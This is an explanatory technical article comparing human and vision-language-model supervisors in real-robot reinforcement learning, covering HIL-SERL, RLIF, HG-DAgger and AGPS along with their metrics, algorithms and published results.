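# Human versus AI feedback in reinforcement learning for robots

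## What does a supervisor do while a robot learns by trial and error?

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error. It tries something, receives a number that scores the outcome, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. A failed attempt has almost no consequences in a simulator, but on a physical robot it takes up time and sometimes breaks parts. Somebody therefore usually stands by during training to show the robot the task, correct its movements, score its attempts and put things back afterwards.

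A supervisor is the person or system that does this work. Until recently it was nearly always a person, but since about 2025 several research groups have tried to hand parts of the work to an automated supervisor, meaning any system that takes the person's place. An automated supervisor that relies on a trained model, and not only on programmed rules, is an AI supervisor.

### Learning to insert a USB plug

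In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to pick up a loose USB cable, plug it into a computer motherboard and let go. Automated supervisors are now usually compared with their system, HIL-SERL. The USB task shows all the parts of the method.

The arm takes an observation ten times a second. Each observation includes pictures from two cameras on the wrist and one at the side, the position and speed of the gripper, and the forces acting on it. The policy, a neural network, turns the observation into an action, which here is a small movement of the gripper (three directions of travel, three of rotation) plus a choice to open it, close it or leave it alone. One attempt, or episode, lasts at most 120 steps, or twelve seconds. The reward is one if the plug is in and zero otherwise, apart from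 a small penalty that discourages needless gripper movements. Engineers call such a reward sparse because nearly every step brings no reward.

The learner tries to maximise the expected sum of γ^t · r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor slightly below one. For the USB task γ was 0.98, so a success at step 60 is worth about 0.30 and one at step 120 about 0.09. A policy that finishes sooner therefore scores higher.

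A second network, the critic, supplies the value estimate. It learns Q(s, a), the discounted reward expected if the robot takes action a in situation s. After each step from s to a new situation s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward for that step and a′ is the action the policy would take next. If the step that seats the plug earns 1, then over many updates the step before it acquires a value near 0.98, the one before that 0.96, and so on back to the start of the movement. Meanwhile, the policy shifts towards actions to which the critic assigns high values.

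Both networks learn from a replay buffer, the store of past steps. HIL-SERL keeps two buffers, one for recorded demonstrations and one for experience gathered during training, and draws half of every training batch from each. The algorithm is "off-policy", which means it can learn from movements the current policy did not choose. It can therefore use a supervisor's movements alongside the robot's own.

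### Why real hardware makes it hard

Credit can spread backwards only after the plug has gone in at least once. An untrained policy moves more or less at random, and random movements almost never seat a connector in a tight slot. Until one does, every target in the update is zero, so the critic cannot learn which movements are better. When Luo and colleagues removed both demonstrations and corrections on three of their other tasks (seating a memory card, fitting a car dashboard panel and flipping an object in a pan), the success rate was 0% on all three. They did not run this test on the USB task, but there is little reason to expect a better result.

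In simulation, researchers can wait longer or run more copies. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) ran 100 simulated robots at once, but its physical experiment had four arms. A real arm running at ten steps a second can't collect data any faster. The USB policy needed 50,000 steps, or about 83 minutes of movement, but the whole run took two and a half hours because it included resets, pauses and computation.

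Trial and error can also damage the robot and the objects it handles. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, the software package that HIL-SERL builds on, warn that an overly stiff controller can bend the fragile pins of a circuit-board component. When a small walking robot was trained in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), its random exploration meant that people had to tighten screws and sometimes replace motors.

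Finally, the scene has to be reset before each new attempt. A simulator does this with one command, but natural settings offer no such mechanism, as *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. In the USB task, 50,000 steps would mean more than 400 attempts even if each ran its full twelve seconds, and something must put the cable back after each one.

### The separate jobs of a supervisor

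These difficulties create several jobs. A person, a trained model or a fixed rule can do each one, and a single experiment often uses all three.

**Giving demonstrations.** Before training, a person steers the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a knob that registers pushes and twists in six directions. Luo and colleagues typically recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations per task, so the buffer held some successes from the start. The demonstrator doesn't have to be human. In Hoque and colleagues' published software, the supervisor can be a remote operator, a fully trained policy or a planning program.

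**Correcting movements.** During an attempt, the supervisor takes over from the policy and moves the robot, for instance when the plug is jammed against the rim of the socket. In HIL-SERL, a person does this. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model, a large model that takes images and text and answers in text. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the work to a system built around a learned value estimate. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of geometric rules derived from one recorded demonstration.

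**Judging attempts.** Each attempt has to be judged a success or a failure, for example by whether a plug is in. A person can label each outcome by hand, or a trained classifier can do it from camera images. HIL-SERL's classifiers typically learned from about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, which an operator collected in around five minutes. The classifier for the USB task was 96% accurate. A rule is enough when the gripper's position shows whether the attempt succeeded, as in SERL's circuit-board task, which assumes that the gripper holds the part rigidly. A judge can also compare two attempts and say which was better, and the learner then fits a reward to many such preference labels.

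**Stopping the robot.** A person can hit a switch, but a hard collision may be over before anyone reacts, so a fixed rule in the control software usually handles part of the job. In SERL, the policy sets a target position ten times a second, and a low-level controller running a thousand times a second pulls the arm towards it rather like a spring, with a force that grows with the gap between the target and the arm. Luo and colleagues therefore clip that gap at a limit Δ, which caps the force at k_p·Δ + 2·k_d·Δ·f (k_p is the stiffness, k_d the damping and f the control frequency). The arm can still move fast through open air, because the controller can advance by up to Δ a hundred times within one step of the policy. A trained model can also do some of the stopping. In simulation, the learner in *Leave no Trace* (2017) broke off attempts before they reached a state from which it could not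 recover.

A scripted motion can reset the scene by pulling out the plug and returning the arm to a starting position. Where objects move freely, SERL trains a second, "backward" policy to undo what the first one did. For example, one policy carries an object to the left-hand bin and the other carries it back. Neither method helps if the robot has damaged itself or is stuck. Hoque and colleagues call that case a hard reset and assign it to a person.

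### What "without human intervention" covers

Chen and colleagues report better sample efficiency than human-supervised methods "with zero human intervention". The quoted phrase is accurate for corrections. In the three papers that included training on a USB task, the other jobs were divided as follows.

| Job | Luo and colleagues (HIL-SERL) | Chen and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
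| Demonstrations | 20, by a person | 20 expert recordings | 1 recording |
| Corrections | Person | Vision-language model | Fixed rules |
| Judging success | Trained classifier | Trained classifier | Person |
| Stopping or confining the arm | Person and force limit | Model-drawn box that the arm may not leave | Rule that returns a stuck arm to a safe point |
| Reset | Script or person (the paper mentions both) | Manual, at least for some tasks | No procedure described |

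Of the jobs in the table, correction passes most cleanly from human to machine. Liu and colleagues automated it completely but labelled success by hand, so someone still had to check how each attempt ended. Chen and colleagues list manual resets among their limitations, above all for a towel-folding task. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, training without people refers instead to rewards and resets. A claim of training without people is best read as covering one job unless the paper shows otherwise.

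Human correction is also still used. *ReF-HIL* (September 2026) starts each task with 20 human demonstrations and continues with corrections made through a SpaceMouse.

### How researchers measure supervision

**Success rate** is the share of test attempts that succeed. In a fair test, the supervisor makes no corrections, because they would make the policy look better than it is. Chen and colleagues ran 10 trials, Deng and colleagues ran 20, Liu and colleagues ran 50, and HIL-SERL used 100 for nearly all of its tasks. A policy with a true success rate of 74% would still succeed in all of 10 trials about one time in twenty. To succeed in all of 100 trials that often, a policy would need a true rate of about 97%.

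**Time to convergence** is the wall-clock time until the policy succeeds in every test attempt. It is related to sample efficiency, which is how little interaction with the world the learner needs, but a slow supervisor can add minutes without adding robot steps. Both depend heavily on the task, and papers use "USB insertion" for several different tasks. Luo and colleagues' robot had to pick the cable up first. In Chen and colleagues' version, the gripper already held the plug and started anywhere within 6 centimetres of its nominal position in each horizontal direction. Liu and colleagues did not vary the start in their main comparison. Training times are therefore mainly useful for comparing methods within one paper, where they all face the same set-up.

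**Human intervention rate** is the share of robot time steps during training in which a person is in control. Deng and colleagues measured it over whole training runs and found 34.3% for HIL-SERL and 14.6% with their own method added. Luo and colleagues plot the same ratio as a running average over 20 episodes, which falls to zero by the end of training, so their final figure is not directly comparable with Deng's total. The "intervention ratio" of Chen and colleagues is based on how many times the supervisor steps in per episode, regardless of how long each intervention lasts.

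Even a careful count of steps leaves out the time an operator spends watching. An operator who watches for an hour and steers for six minutes of it has an intervention rate of 10% but was occupied for the full hour. The human rate may also be low even when machines make many corrections. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the human intervention rate across five tasks was only 0.77%, but on a ring-transfer task the learning policy initially had 35.78% of the control. Automated helpers presumably had most of the rest. The policy's share had risen to 90.51% by the end.

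The **supervision ratio** is the number of robots one supervisor can serve at a time. Chen and colleagues describe human correction as limited to one robot per supervisor. Hoque and colleagues also assume that a person can help only one robot at a time, but they let a few people serve a larger fleet by sending each person to the robot that needs help most. In their physical experiment, two people supervised four robot arms.

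### From human reward to foundation models

In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented TAMER, in which a person watches the learner and signals approval or disapproval. The learner builds a model of those signals and picks the actions that the model rates highest, so human judgement replaces a programmed reward. DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, addressed a problem with learning from demonstrations. A policy that only imitates makes small errors, which lead it into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes more errors. In DAgger, the learner acts, an expert provides the right actions for the situations it reached, and the policy is retrained on those answers. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, the person takes over the controls when the policy does badly. HIL-SERL's corrections work the same way, but with reinforcement learning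 instead of imitation.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that people could train simulated robots and game-playing agents by comparing pairs of short video clips, with no reward function and no demonstration of the task. Foundation models, large models trained on very broad data, were first used as judges, and Luo and colleagues cited work from 2022 and 2023 that derived rewards from them. Correcting a moving arm is harder for such a model because it must specify where the gripper should go in three-dimensional space while training is under way. Chen and colleagues published their attempt at this in February 2026.

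## How do human corrections speed up robot learning?

Demonstrations give a robot some successes to learn from, but during training it soon gets into positions the demonstrations didn't cover. A person who takes over at that moment can show it how to recover. HIL-SERL relies on these takeovers, and later systems such as *UniIntervene++* keep HIL-SERL's learning algorithm but replace most of the person's work.

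### What corrections add to demonstrations

SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, trained robots using demonstrations and the robots' own practice. Luo and colleagues used it to train policies for circuit-board insertion, cable routing and object relocation in 25 to 50 minutes per policy on average. According to SERL's documentation, peg insertion should reach 100% success within 30 minutes in the simplest case. The software already let a person take over with a SpaceMouse, but the documentation recommends this for recording demonstrations and testing the robot, whereas HIL-SERL made takeovers part of training.

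Luo and colleagues measured what the takeovers contributed by removing them and giving the learner 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. Success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory card and to 0% on the car dashboard panel. A shortage of human data is unlikely to explain the drop, since 200 demonstrations at about ten seconds each amount to more than half an hour of steering.

Without corrections, the robot still learned to flip an object in a pan with 100% success. The flip is a fast movement that the policy mostly plans in advance, whereas inserting a memory card requires constant small adjustments as the card touches the slot. Corrections probably matter most in tasks like card insertion, where the robot can go slightly wrong in many ways and has time to recover.

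### A training run, step by step

The operator first collects images for the success classifier. They steer the robot through the task and press a button on the SpaceMouse when it is complete, which labels those images as successes and the rest as failures. They add more examples of any cases the classifier gets wrong. They then record demonstrations into the demonstration buffer and start training.

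Two programs run at the same time. One moves the robot with the current policy and sends the robot's experience to the other, which updates the networks on a graphics processor and periodically sends back a newer policy.

The operator can take over at any step and as often as they like within an attempt. The classifier keeps checking for success, so an attempt that the operator rescues can still earn the reward.

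HIL-SERL records the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation at each step. It stores the operator's steps in both the demonstration buffer and the replay buffer, but the policy's own steps only in the replay buffer. Since half of every training batch comes from each buffer, training uses an operator's step more often, on average, than one of the policy's own.

The difference grows during training. Suppose the demonstrations contain 1,200 steps and the robot has since made 2,000, of which the operator steered 400. The demonstration buffer then holds 1,600 steps and the replay buffer 2,000, and a corrected step is used in training 2.25 times as often as one of the policy's own steps. By the time the robot has made 30,000 steps, 1,000 of them under the operator's control, the ratio is about 15. Early corrections therefore keep much of their influence after the operator stops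 steering.

A human correction changes the policy only by changing the critic's estimate of which movements lead to success. Training adjusts the policy to maximise E[Q(s, a)] + α·H, where Q is the critic's value estimate, H measures how varied the policy's actions are and α sets how much variety counts. This objective has no term that rewards the policy for imitating the operator.

### Why a correction is worth more than random movement

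In a simplified plug-insertion task, a robot must make five correct moves in a row. Each move has six possible directions, and any wrong one jams the plug. Five random moves will seat the plug with probability (1/6)^5, or once in 7,776 tries on average, and the other tries earn no reward.

An operator who knows the route can insert the plug in five moves. With a discount factor of 0.98, as in the USB task, the critic can learn a value for each move, from 0.92 for the first to 1 for the last. After five moves, the corrected robot has almost certainly learned something about the route, while an uncorrected robot may not have.

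A correction can be even shorter if the policy can already do part of the task. Suppose it makes the first three of five moves correctly but always jams at the fourth. The operator takes over there and supplies only the last two moves. Once the fourth and fifth moves have values of 0.98 and 1, the next updates give the policy's third move a value of 0.96, because it leads to the place where the correction began. A new demonstration would have repeated three moves the policy could already make.

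The robot's own exploration also becomes more productive. If the policy has learned only the last two moves, the robot has to find the first three by moving randomly, which succeeds on average once in 216 tries. A real task is much harder, because an attempt at the memory-card task can last 100 steps and each movement has six continuous dimensions. Luo and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that the experience a learner needs grows with the number of situations and actions and the length of the task.

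They also looked for this effect in the memory-card task by mapping where the gripper went at different stages of training. The positions gradually formed a funnel, wide at the varied starting points and narrow at the slot. To see where precision mattered, they added random noise between −0.2 and 0.2 to each action, on a scale from −1 to 1, and calculated how much the critic's value varied over 100 samples. A large variance means that a slightly different movement would be much worse. Inside the funnel, both the values and their variance increased. Training had concentrated around the demonstrations and corrections, and the critic had learned which small errors there were harmful. This analysis covers one task and relies on reading heatmaps, so it illustrates the explanation more than it tests it.

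Corrections can also cause the critic to overestimate values. Luo and colleagues warn operators against persistently making long interventions that end in success, because the resulting overestimates can make training unstable, especially early on. The update rule suggests why. If the operator rescues every jammed plug, the critic is trained on jams followed by success and may assign a high value to anything the policy does while the plug is jammed, including pushing harder. That estimate comes down only if the policy sometimes fails on its own. The advice is hard to follow completely, since Luo and colleagues themselves made long interventions at the start of training, when the policy could do little alone.

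### Results against imitation learning

Each of the twelve HIL-SERL policies below succeeded in all 100 test attempts. The imitation column gives the success rate of a policy that learned by copying people.

| Task | Training (hours) | Robot steps | Imitation success | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 | 32,000 | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
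| Solid-state drive | 1 | 21,000 | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| USB pick-up and insertion | 2.5 | 50,000 | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| USB cable into a clip | 1.25 | 28,000 | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 31,000 | 77% | 6.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 36,000 | 79% | 5.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 18,000 | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Car dashboard panel | 2 | 36,000 | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
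| Handover between two arms | 2.5 | 43,000 | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Timing belt on pulleys | 6 | 108,000 | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whipping a block from a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 10,000 | 8% | not given | not given |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 25,000 | 46% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

For the first ten tasks, Luo and colleagues trained the imitation policy with HG-DAgger, using the same number of demonstrations and training attempts as HIL-SERL and aiming for a similar number of interventions per attempt. Its average success rate was 54%. The paper's average of 49.7% also includes Jenga and pan flipping, where the comparison policy simply copied demonstrations, 50 for Jenga and 200 for pan flipping. Nobody corrected the robot during the Jenga task, because a person could not usefully intervene while it cracked a whip. HIL-SERL learned that task from 30 demonstrations and a human verdict at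 the end of each attempt.

Small errors add up when a robot has to complete several stages in a row. Luo and colleagues chained the three shelf policies together and allowed up to two attempts per stage. HIL-SERL assembled the whole shelf in 10 of 10 trials, and the imitation policies did so once.

HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt against 9.6 for imitation. Imitation gives a robot no incentive to move faster than the person it copies, whereas discounting makes a reward worth more the sooner the robot receives it. The speed gain was very small in pan flipping.

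As the human intervention rate fell to zero, the success rate rose and attempts became shorter. The interventions also changed from long stretches of steering to brief nudges. With HG-DAgger, the success rate fluctuated and the intervention rate did not consistently fall. Its recorded success rate was probably too high, since many of the successes came after a person had stepped in.

However, the 100 unassisted attempts in the final tests are better evidence that the policy could work without help than the falling intervention curve is. The operator decides how often to intervene, and HIL-SERL's project page describes gradually reducing interventions as the policy improves, so some of the decline reflects the training plan.

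Luo and colleagues ran both sides of the comparison themselves and did not report how much the results varied across repeated training runs. They varied the starting positions by only a few centimetres, or not at all, and did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings. When Deng and colleagues used HIL-SERL as a baseline on five tasks of their own, it averaged 81%.

### Three readings of the same correction

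Suppose the policy pushes a plug against the rim of its socket at step 40. The operator takes over at step 41, lifts the plug, lines it up again and seats it at step 50. HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and a method called RLIF would each learn something different from this attempt.

| Method | Steps it learns from | The push at step 40 | The operator's steps 41 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 41 to 50 | Left out | Movements to copy |
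| HIL-SERL | All 50 | Reward of 0 | Reward of 1 at step 50, 0 before; stored in both buffers |
| RLIF | All 50 | Reward of −1 | Reward of 0 |

In the original DAgger, the expert supplies the right actions without being fully in control of the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this can make the system less safe, and that people choose worse actions when the machine seems to respond late to their commands. In simulated and real driving, their variant, which lets the expert take over, did better than both DAgger and plain copying.

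The learner adjusts the policy to make the expert's actions more probable, typically by minimising −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in situation s. In theory, the total shortfall from plain copying can grow with the square of the task's length. DAgger-style corrections reduce this to linear growth if the corrections are close to optimal. If the operator in the example lifts the plug higher than necessary, HG-DAgger will learn to do the same.

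The method needs no reward and is still used. RLinf's *Using HG-DAgger with Franka*, a software guide, applies it to the large pretrained robot policies π₀ and π₀.₅ and saves only the expert's steps for training.

HIL-SERL treats the operator's movements as additional off-policy data and estimates their value from what happened next. If the policy learns the ten-step recovery, the push at step 40 has a value of about 0.82 (0.98^10). If the robot later finds an approach that seats the plug two steps after step 40, that approach is worth about 0.96. The policy will come to prefer it, even though nobody labelled the push as a mistake or demonstrated the alternative.

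A clumsy correction can therefore help without limiting how good the final policy can become. Luo and colleagues argue that this is why HIL-SERL's advantage over HG-DAgger tends to grow as human corrections get worse. When they forced the robot's gripper open during some tasks, the policy picked the object up again and continued, which they attribute to its own exploration. However, HIL-SERL needs a reliable way to detect success, since the reward determines which corrections were good.

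**An intervention can signal that the preceding behaviour was bad.** *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the decision to intervene as the reward. The last step before a takeover receives −1 and every other step receives 0. The robot is trained only to avoid future interventions, with no information about whether the task succeeded. The penalty spreads back to earlier steps, so step 30 in the example would have a value of about −0.82 if it always led to the same jam.

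The method suits people who can recognise a mistake but not fix it well. Luo, Dong and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid the situation.

Simulated tests compared RLIF with HG-DAgger using artificial experts of different skill. In a task where a robotic hand rotates a pen, RLIF scored 64 and HG-DAgger scored 29 with an expert that performed at about 10% of the reference score. With an expert at about 90%, the scores were 88 and 73. The timing of interventions also mattered, as RLIF scored only 43 when the 90% expert intervened at random moments.

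The simulated experts chose their actions with one policy but decided when to intervene using a separate value estimate, which could be much more accurate than their own actions. A real beginner might lack this advantage. An expert intervened with probability β, for example 0.95, when the estimate rated the expert's action more than a margin δ above the learner's, and otherwise with probability 1 − β. As Luo, Dong and colleagues made the estimate less accurate, the learned policy got worse.

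Their mathematical result has the same dependence. Let V* be the best achievable return, V_exp the return from the expert's own movements and V_ref the return from the policy behind the expert's judgement. Under their model of when experts intervene, the shortfall of a DAgger policy is at most

V* − V_exp + δε/(1 − γ),

where ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the relevant expert. For RLIF, the first part becomes the smaller of V* − V_exp and V* − V_ref. DAgger's guarantee depends on how well the expert moves, while RLIF can rely on the expert's judgement if that is better.

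RLIF also learned from interventions by real people. On a physical arm, it learned to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, reaching 100% success in 20 minutes, including resets and computation. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. The operator has to interrupt attempts that are harmless but making no progress, because if they stepped in only to prevent collisions, a robot that stood still would never be penalised.

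*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two later systems that use corrections. RaC learns from them how to recover during long tasks, and HAPO uses them to steer large pretrained robot policies away from poor movements.

### What the operator does, minute by minute

The settings for the memory-card task give a rough idea of the operator's workload. Training lasts 90 minutes once the classifier and demonstrations are ready. The robot takes 32,000 steps in attempts of at most 100 steps each, so the operator sees at least 320 attempts, which means a new one starts at least every 17 seconds on average.

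In the first minutes, the policy can barely move towards the slot, so the operator watches the card, takes over often and steers for long stretches to show how the task can succeed from different positions. The operator must also hand back control so the robot can explore. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improves faster when people make specific corrections and otherwise leave it alone.

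As the policy improves, the operator waits longer before stepping in and makes shorter corrections, perhaps straightening a card tilted in the gripper. Towards the end they mostly watch, ready to take over or stop the arm. A script returns the arm to the start after each attempt, but occasionally the card goes back into a holder so the robot can grip it slightly differently. Other tasks need more handling. For the timing belt, a person reset the scene before every attempt, at least 540 times in six hours.

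The operator therefore repeatedly decides when to take control, what movement to make and when to give control back. Deciding when to take control is hard because many bad attempts look harmless. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the human effort to attempts that are safe but make no progress. A force limit will not detect a robot that hovers beside the slot for ten seconds, so an automated supervisor also needs to recognise progress. Giving control back matters too, because a policy that always receives help gets little practice at finishing the task alone.

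The learning algorithm needs no change when a machine takes over making corrections. *UniIntervene++* keeps HIL-SERL's update rule and stores automated corrections in both buffers, as HIL-SERL does with human ones. A person keeps an override for safety. The machine has to supply the operator's judgement every few seconds for an hour or more.

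## How can a vision-language model take over the corrections?

In Agent-guided Policy Search (AGPS), Chen and colleagues used software instead of a human operator to decide when and how to correct the robot. The robot still learns much as it does in HIL-SERL. The software, or "agent," is a vision-language model (VLM) called Qwen3-VL, together with programs it can call to measure positions and move the arm.

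The model has 235 billion parameters and runs on a server with eight graphics processors. It is too slow to choose ten movements a second, so the policy continues to control the robot, and FLOAT, a program that needs much less computation, determines when to call the model.

### How FLOAT detects a bad attempt

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced FLOAT to alert human operators when one of several robots needed help. FLOAT measures how far the current attempt has strayed from recorded demonstrations.

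In AGPS, a pretrained image network called DINOv2 first turns each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar-looking scenes. The dissimilarity of two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is close to zero for nearly identical views.

FLOAT then compares the whole attempt with a whole demonstration, using a method called optimal transport. Each sequence of images has a total weight of one, divided equally among its images. The program looks for the cheapest way to move the weight from one sequence to the other:

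d = min Σ C_ij · μ_ij

Here C_ij is the dissimilarity between image i of the demonstration and image j of the attempt, and μ_ij is the weight moved between them. All the weight has to be moved, so every image in the demonstration must be matched to at least one image in the attempt. FLOAT repeats this calculation for each demonstration and uses the lowest result as the attempt's deviation score.

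Suppose a demonstration has two images, one of the plug above the socket and one of the plug inserted. In a good attempt, each image differs from its counterpart by 0.05, so the score is 0.05. In a second attempt, the robot only hovers above the socket. Half the weight must still go to the "inserted" image, and if the dissimilarity there is 0.6, the score rises to 0.325. In a third attempt, the robot hovers for three images out of four and then inserts the plug. That attempt succeeds but scores about 0.19, because the robot hovered for too much of the attempt. Scores taken partway through an attempt are harder to interpret, since the end of the demonstration has no counterpart yet.

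AGPS calls the agent when the score exceeds a threshold. Chen and colleagues describe the threshold as the 95th percentile of scores from successful experience in the replay buffer. About one in twenty of those scores is above it, so AGPS will sometimes call the agent when nothing is wrong. Their pseudocode instead computes the threshold from the expert demonstrations before training starts. The buffer has no successes at that point, so the software may start with the demonstrations and update the threshold later. If so, the threshold will change as the policy finds its own ways of succeeding, and the number of calls can fall partly because of that change.

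Yu and colleagues tested FLOAT on robots that had learned by imitation. Its accuracy was nearly 95% across four tasks, which they define as the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag. In a separate comparison with two other detectors, its accuracy was 94.5% for pouring marbles but only 80.2% for hanging a mug on a holder. In the mug task, FLOAT missed about 22% of the failures and raised a false alarm in about 18% of the successful attempts. One false alarm came when the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug, like the slow attempt in the example above. FLOAT also reacted late to some subtle early mistakes, because it can detect a deviation only after it has happened.

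These figures may not carry over to AGPS. Yu and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task and embeddings from the robot's own trained policy. They also adjusted the threshold during 30 calibration attempts, based on whether FLOAT missed a failure or raised a false alarm. AGPS uses 10 or 20 demonstrations, and its policy starts with almost no skill.

### From a camera image to a movement

When FLOAT triggers, the robot pauses and the agent examines the scene. The agent then either moves the arm itself, which Chen and colleagues call action guidance, or limits where the policy may explore, which they call exploration pruning.

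Either way, the agent needs to know where things are. The VLM marks useful points in the image, such as the USB port or the tip of a hook, and a depth camera supplies the distance to each one. A standard formula then converts the image point u into a position in the robot's coordinates:

P = R⁻¹ · (D(u) · K⁻¹[u, 1] − t)

D(u) is the measured depth and K describes the camera's optics, so the product gives the point's position relative to the camera. R and t give the camera's orientation and position relative to the robot's base.

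When the model marks a point slightly wrong in the image, the corresponding position in space is also wrong. For a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, a five-pixel error on a point half a metre away becomes an error of about 4 millimetres. That hardly matters for hanging something on a large hook, but it is far too much for inserting a USB plug.

For action guidance, the agent builds a short plan from ready-made movements such as "lift", "grasp", "release" and "move to this point". One command moves the gripper by the distance between two marked points. To hang a loop on a hook, for example, the agent can specify the movement from the loop to the hook without working out the gripper's final position. The programs turn the plan into waypoints that the arm follows.

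For exploration pruning, the agent draws a three-dimensional box around the part of the workspace that matters. The policy still chooses the movements, but the software masks any action that would take the gripper outside the box. The robot can then learn the fine adjustments by trial and error near where they are needed.

A memory stores earlier boxes, so the agent can reuse one from a successful attempt without asking the VLM to analyze the scene again. The pseudocode adds each new box to the memory as soon as the agent draws it, so any check on whether the box worked would have to happen when the agent retrieves it.

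In the pseudocode, AGPS stores the agent's steps only in the online buffer, alongside the policy's own, so they get no extra weight in training. HIL-SERL instead stores corrections in both of its buffers.

### When the box applies

In Chen and colleagues' pseudocode, the software masks any action leading outside the box only while the deviation score is above the threshold and the agent has chosen exploration pruning. Once the score falls, the policy can move freely again. Their written description is less specific, placing the masking "during RL training", which suggests that the box is always there.

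A permanent box would reduce the search throughout training, but the policy might never learn what to do outside it. A temporary box gives the policy some practice without help. This box would disappear as the agent is called less often, so the policy would have to work unaided well before the final tests. Only a permanent box reliably limits where the arm can go, because under the pseudocode the arm is unconfined until FLOAT detects a problem.

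### Results on three tasks

The robot had to insert a USB plug, hang a Chinese knot (a decorative knotted cord) on a hook and fold a towel. Chen and colleagues also tested the agent without reinforcement learning, by having it plan movements from the image and carry them out. The table shows how often this worked and the sequence of movements suggested in the prompt for each task.

| Task | Demonstrations for FLOAT | Success of the agent alone | Sequence suggested in the prompt |
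|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 20 | 0% | Lift if there is a risk of collision, then advance from the plug tip to the socket |
| Knot hanging | 20 | 90% | Lift, move above the hook, descend |
| Towel folding | 10 | 70% | Grasp one corner, lift, move above the target corner, release |

Chen and colleagues compared AGPS with two human-supervised baselines, HIL-SERL and HIL-ConRFT. HIL-ConRFT adds human interventions to a method for fine-tuning large pretrained robot policies, and here it started from a policy called Octo. They report that AGPS learned more efficiently than these baselines.

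On the USB task, AGPS reached 40% success at step 400 and 100% at step 600, after 8 minutes. HIL-SERL took longer. SERL, which uses demonstrations but no corrections, stayed at 0%.

Knot hanging took longer because the cord bends and swings. AGPS had a 90% success rate after 42 minutes and 100% after 50. HIL-SERL stayed at 0% until minute 42, which Chen and colleagues attribute to inconsistent human corrections. SERL again never succeeded.

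These learning curves are coarse. The curves for the USB and knot tasks each have four checkpoints, with ten test attempts per checkpoint. The agent alone hung the knot in 90% of trials, and a method that succeeds 90% of the time would score ten out of ten in about 35% of such tests. The knot results therefore can't show that the trained policy is more reliable than the agent that helped to train it, though the policy has the advantage of working without a large model.

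The 600 steps on the USB curve are probably updates to the neural networks, not movements of the arm. The robot acts ten times a second, so it could make 4,800 movements in 8 minutes.

What counts as a step affects how to read the test of the memory. On the USB task, AGPS converged by step 800 with the memory and by step 1,600 without it. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to fewer calls to the VLM. That explanation makes sense if steps are updates, because learning runs in a separate program that can continue while the robot waits for the agent. Without the memory, the robot would wait more, and the learner would spend more of its updates on old experience. If steps were movements, fewer calls wouldn't reduce the number of steps. The run with the memory took 800 steps, compared with 600 in the main comparison, so results for the same task can differ by at least 200 steps.

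FLOAT called the agent less often as training went on. Chen and colleagues counted the calls in every ten attempts. For USB insertion, calls peaked early and reached zero by attempt 45. For knot hanging, they started at ten and approached zero around attempt 100. The decline is consistent with the policy having learned from the guidance but, as with HIL-SERL, the test scores are better evidence, because FLOAT only measures how closely an attempt resembles successful examples.

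### Why an agent that can't insert a plug still helps

The agent on its own failed every time it tried to insert the USB plug. Chen and colleagues say it isn't precise enough, because it picks a target and moves there without further feedback, while insertion needs sub-millimetre accuracy. AGPS still learned the task faster than HIL-SERL did, and they attribute this to the box, which stops the robot from wasting time where it can't succeed.

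The sizes involved make this plausible. The gripper's starting positions covered a square 12 centimetres wide, or 144 square centimetres. The VLM's prompt specifies a margin of about 1 to 1.5 centimetres around the port, which gives a box 2 to 3 centimetres wide with an area of 4 to 9 square centimetres. The policy then has to search only 1/36 to 1/16 of the original area. An error of 4 millimetres would ruin an insertion, but it would still leave the port inside the box.

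The box may correct the arm's movements as well as limit them. Most of the starting positions are outside a box that small, so if the software enforces the limit by shifting each target to the nearest point inside, the arm will move towards the port whatever the policy outputs.

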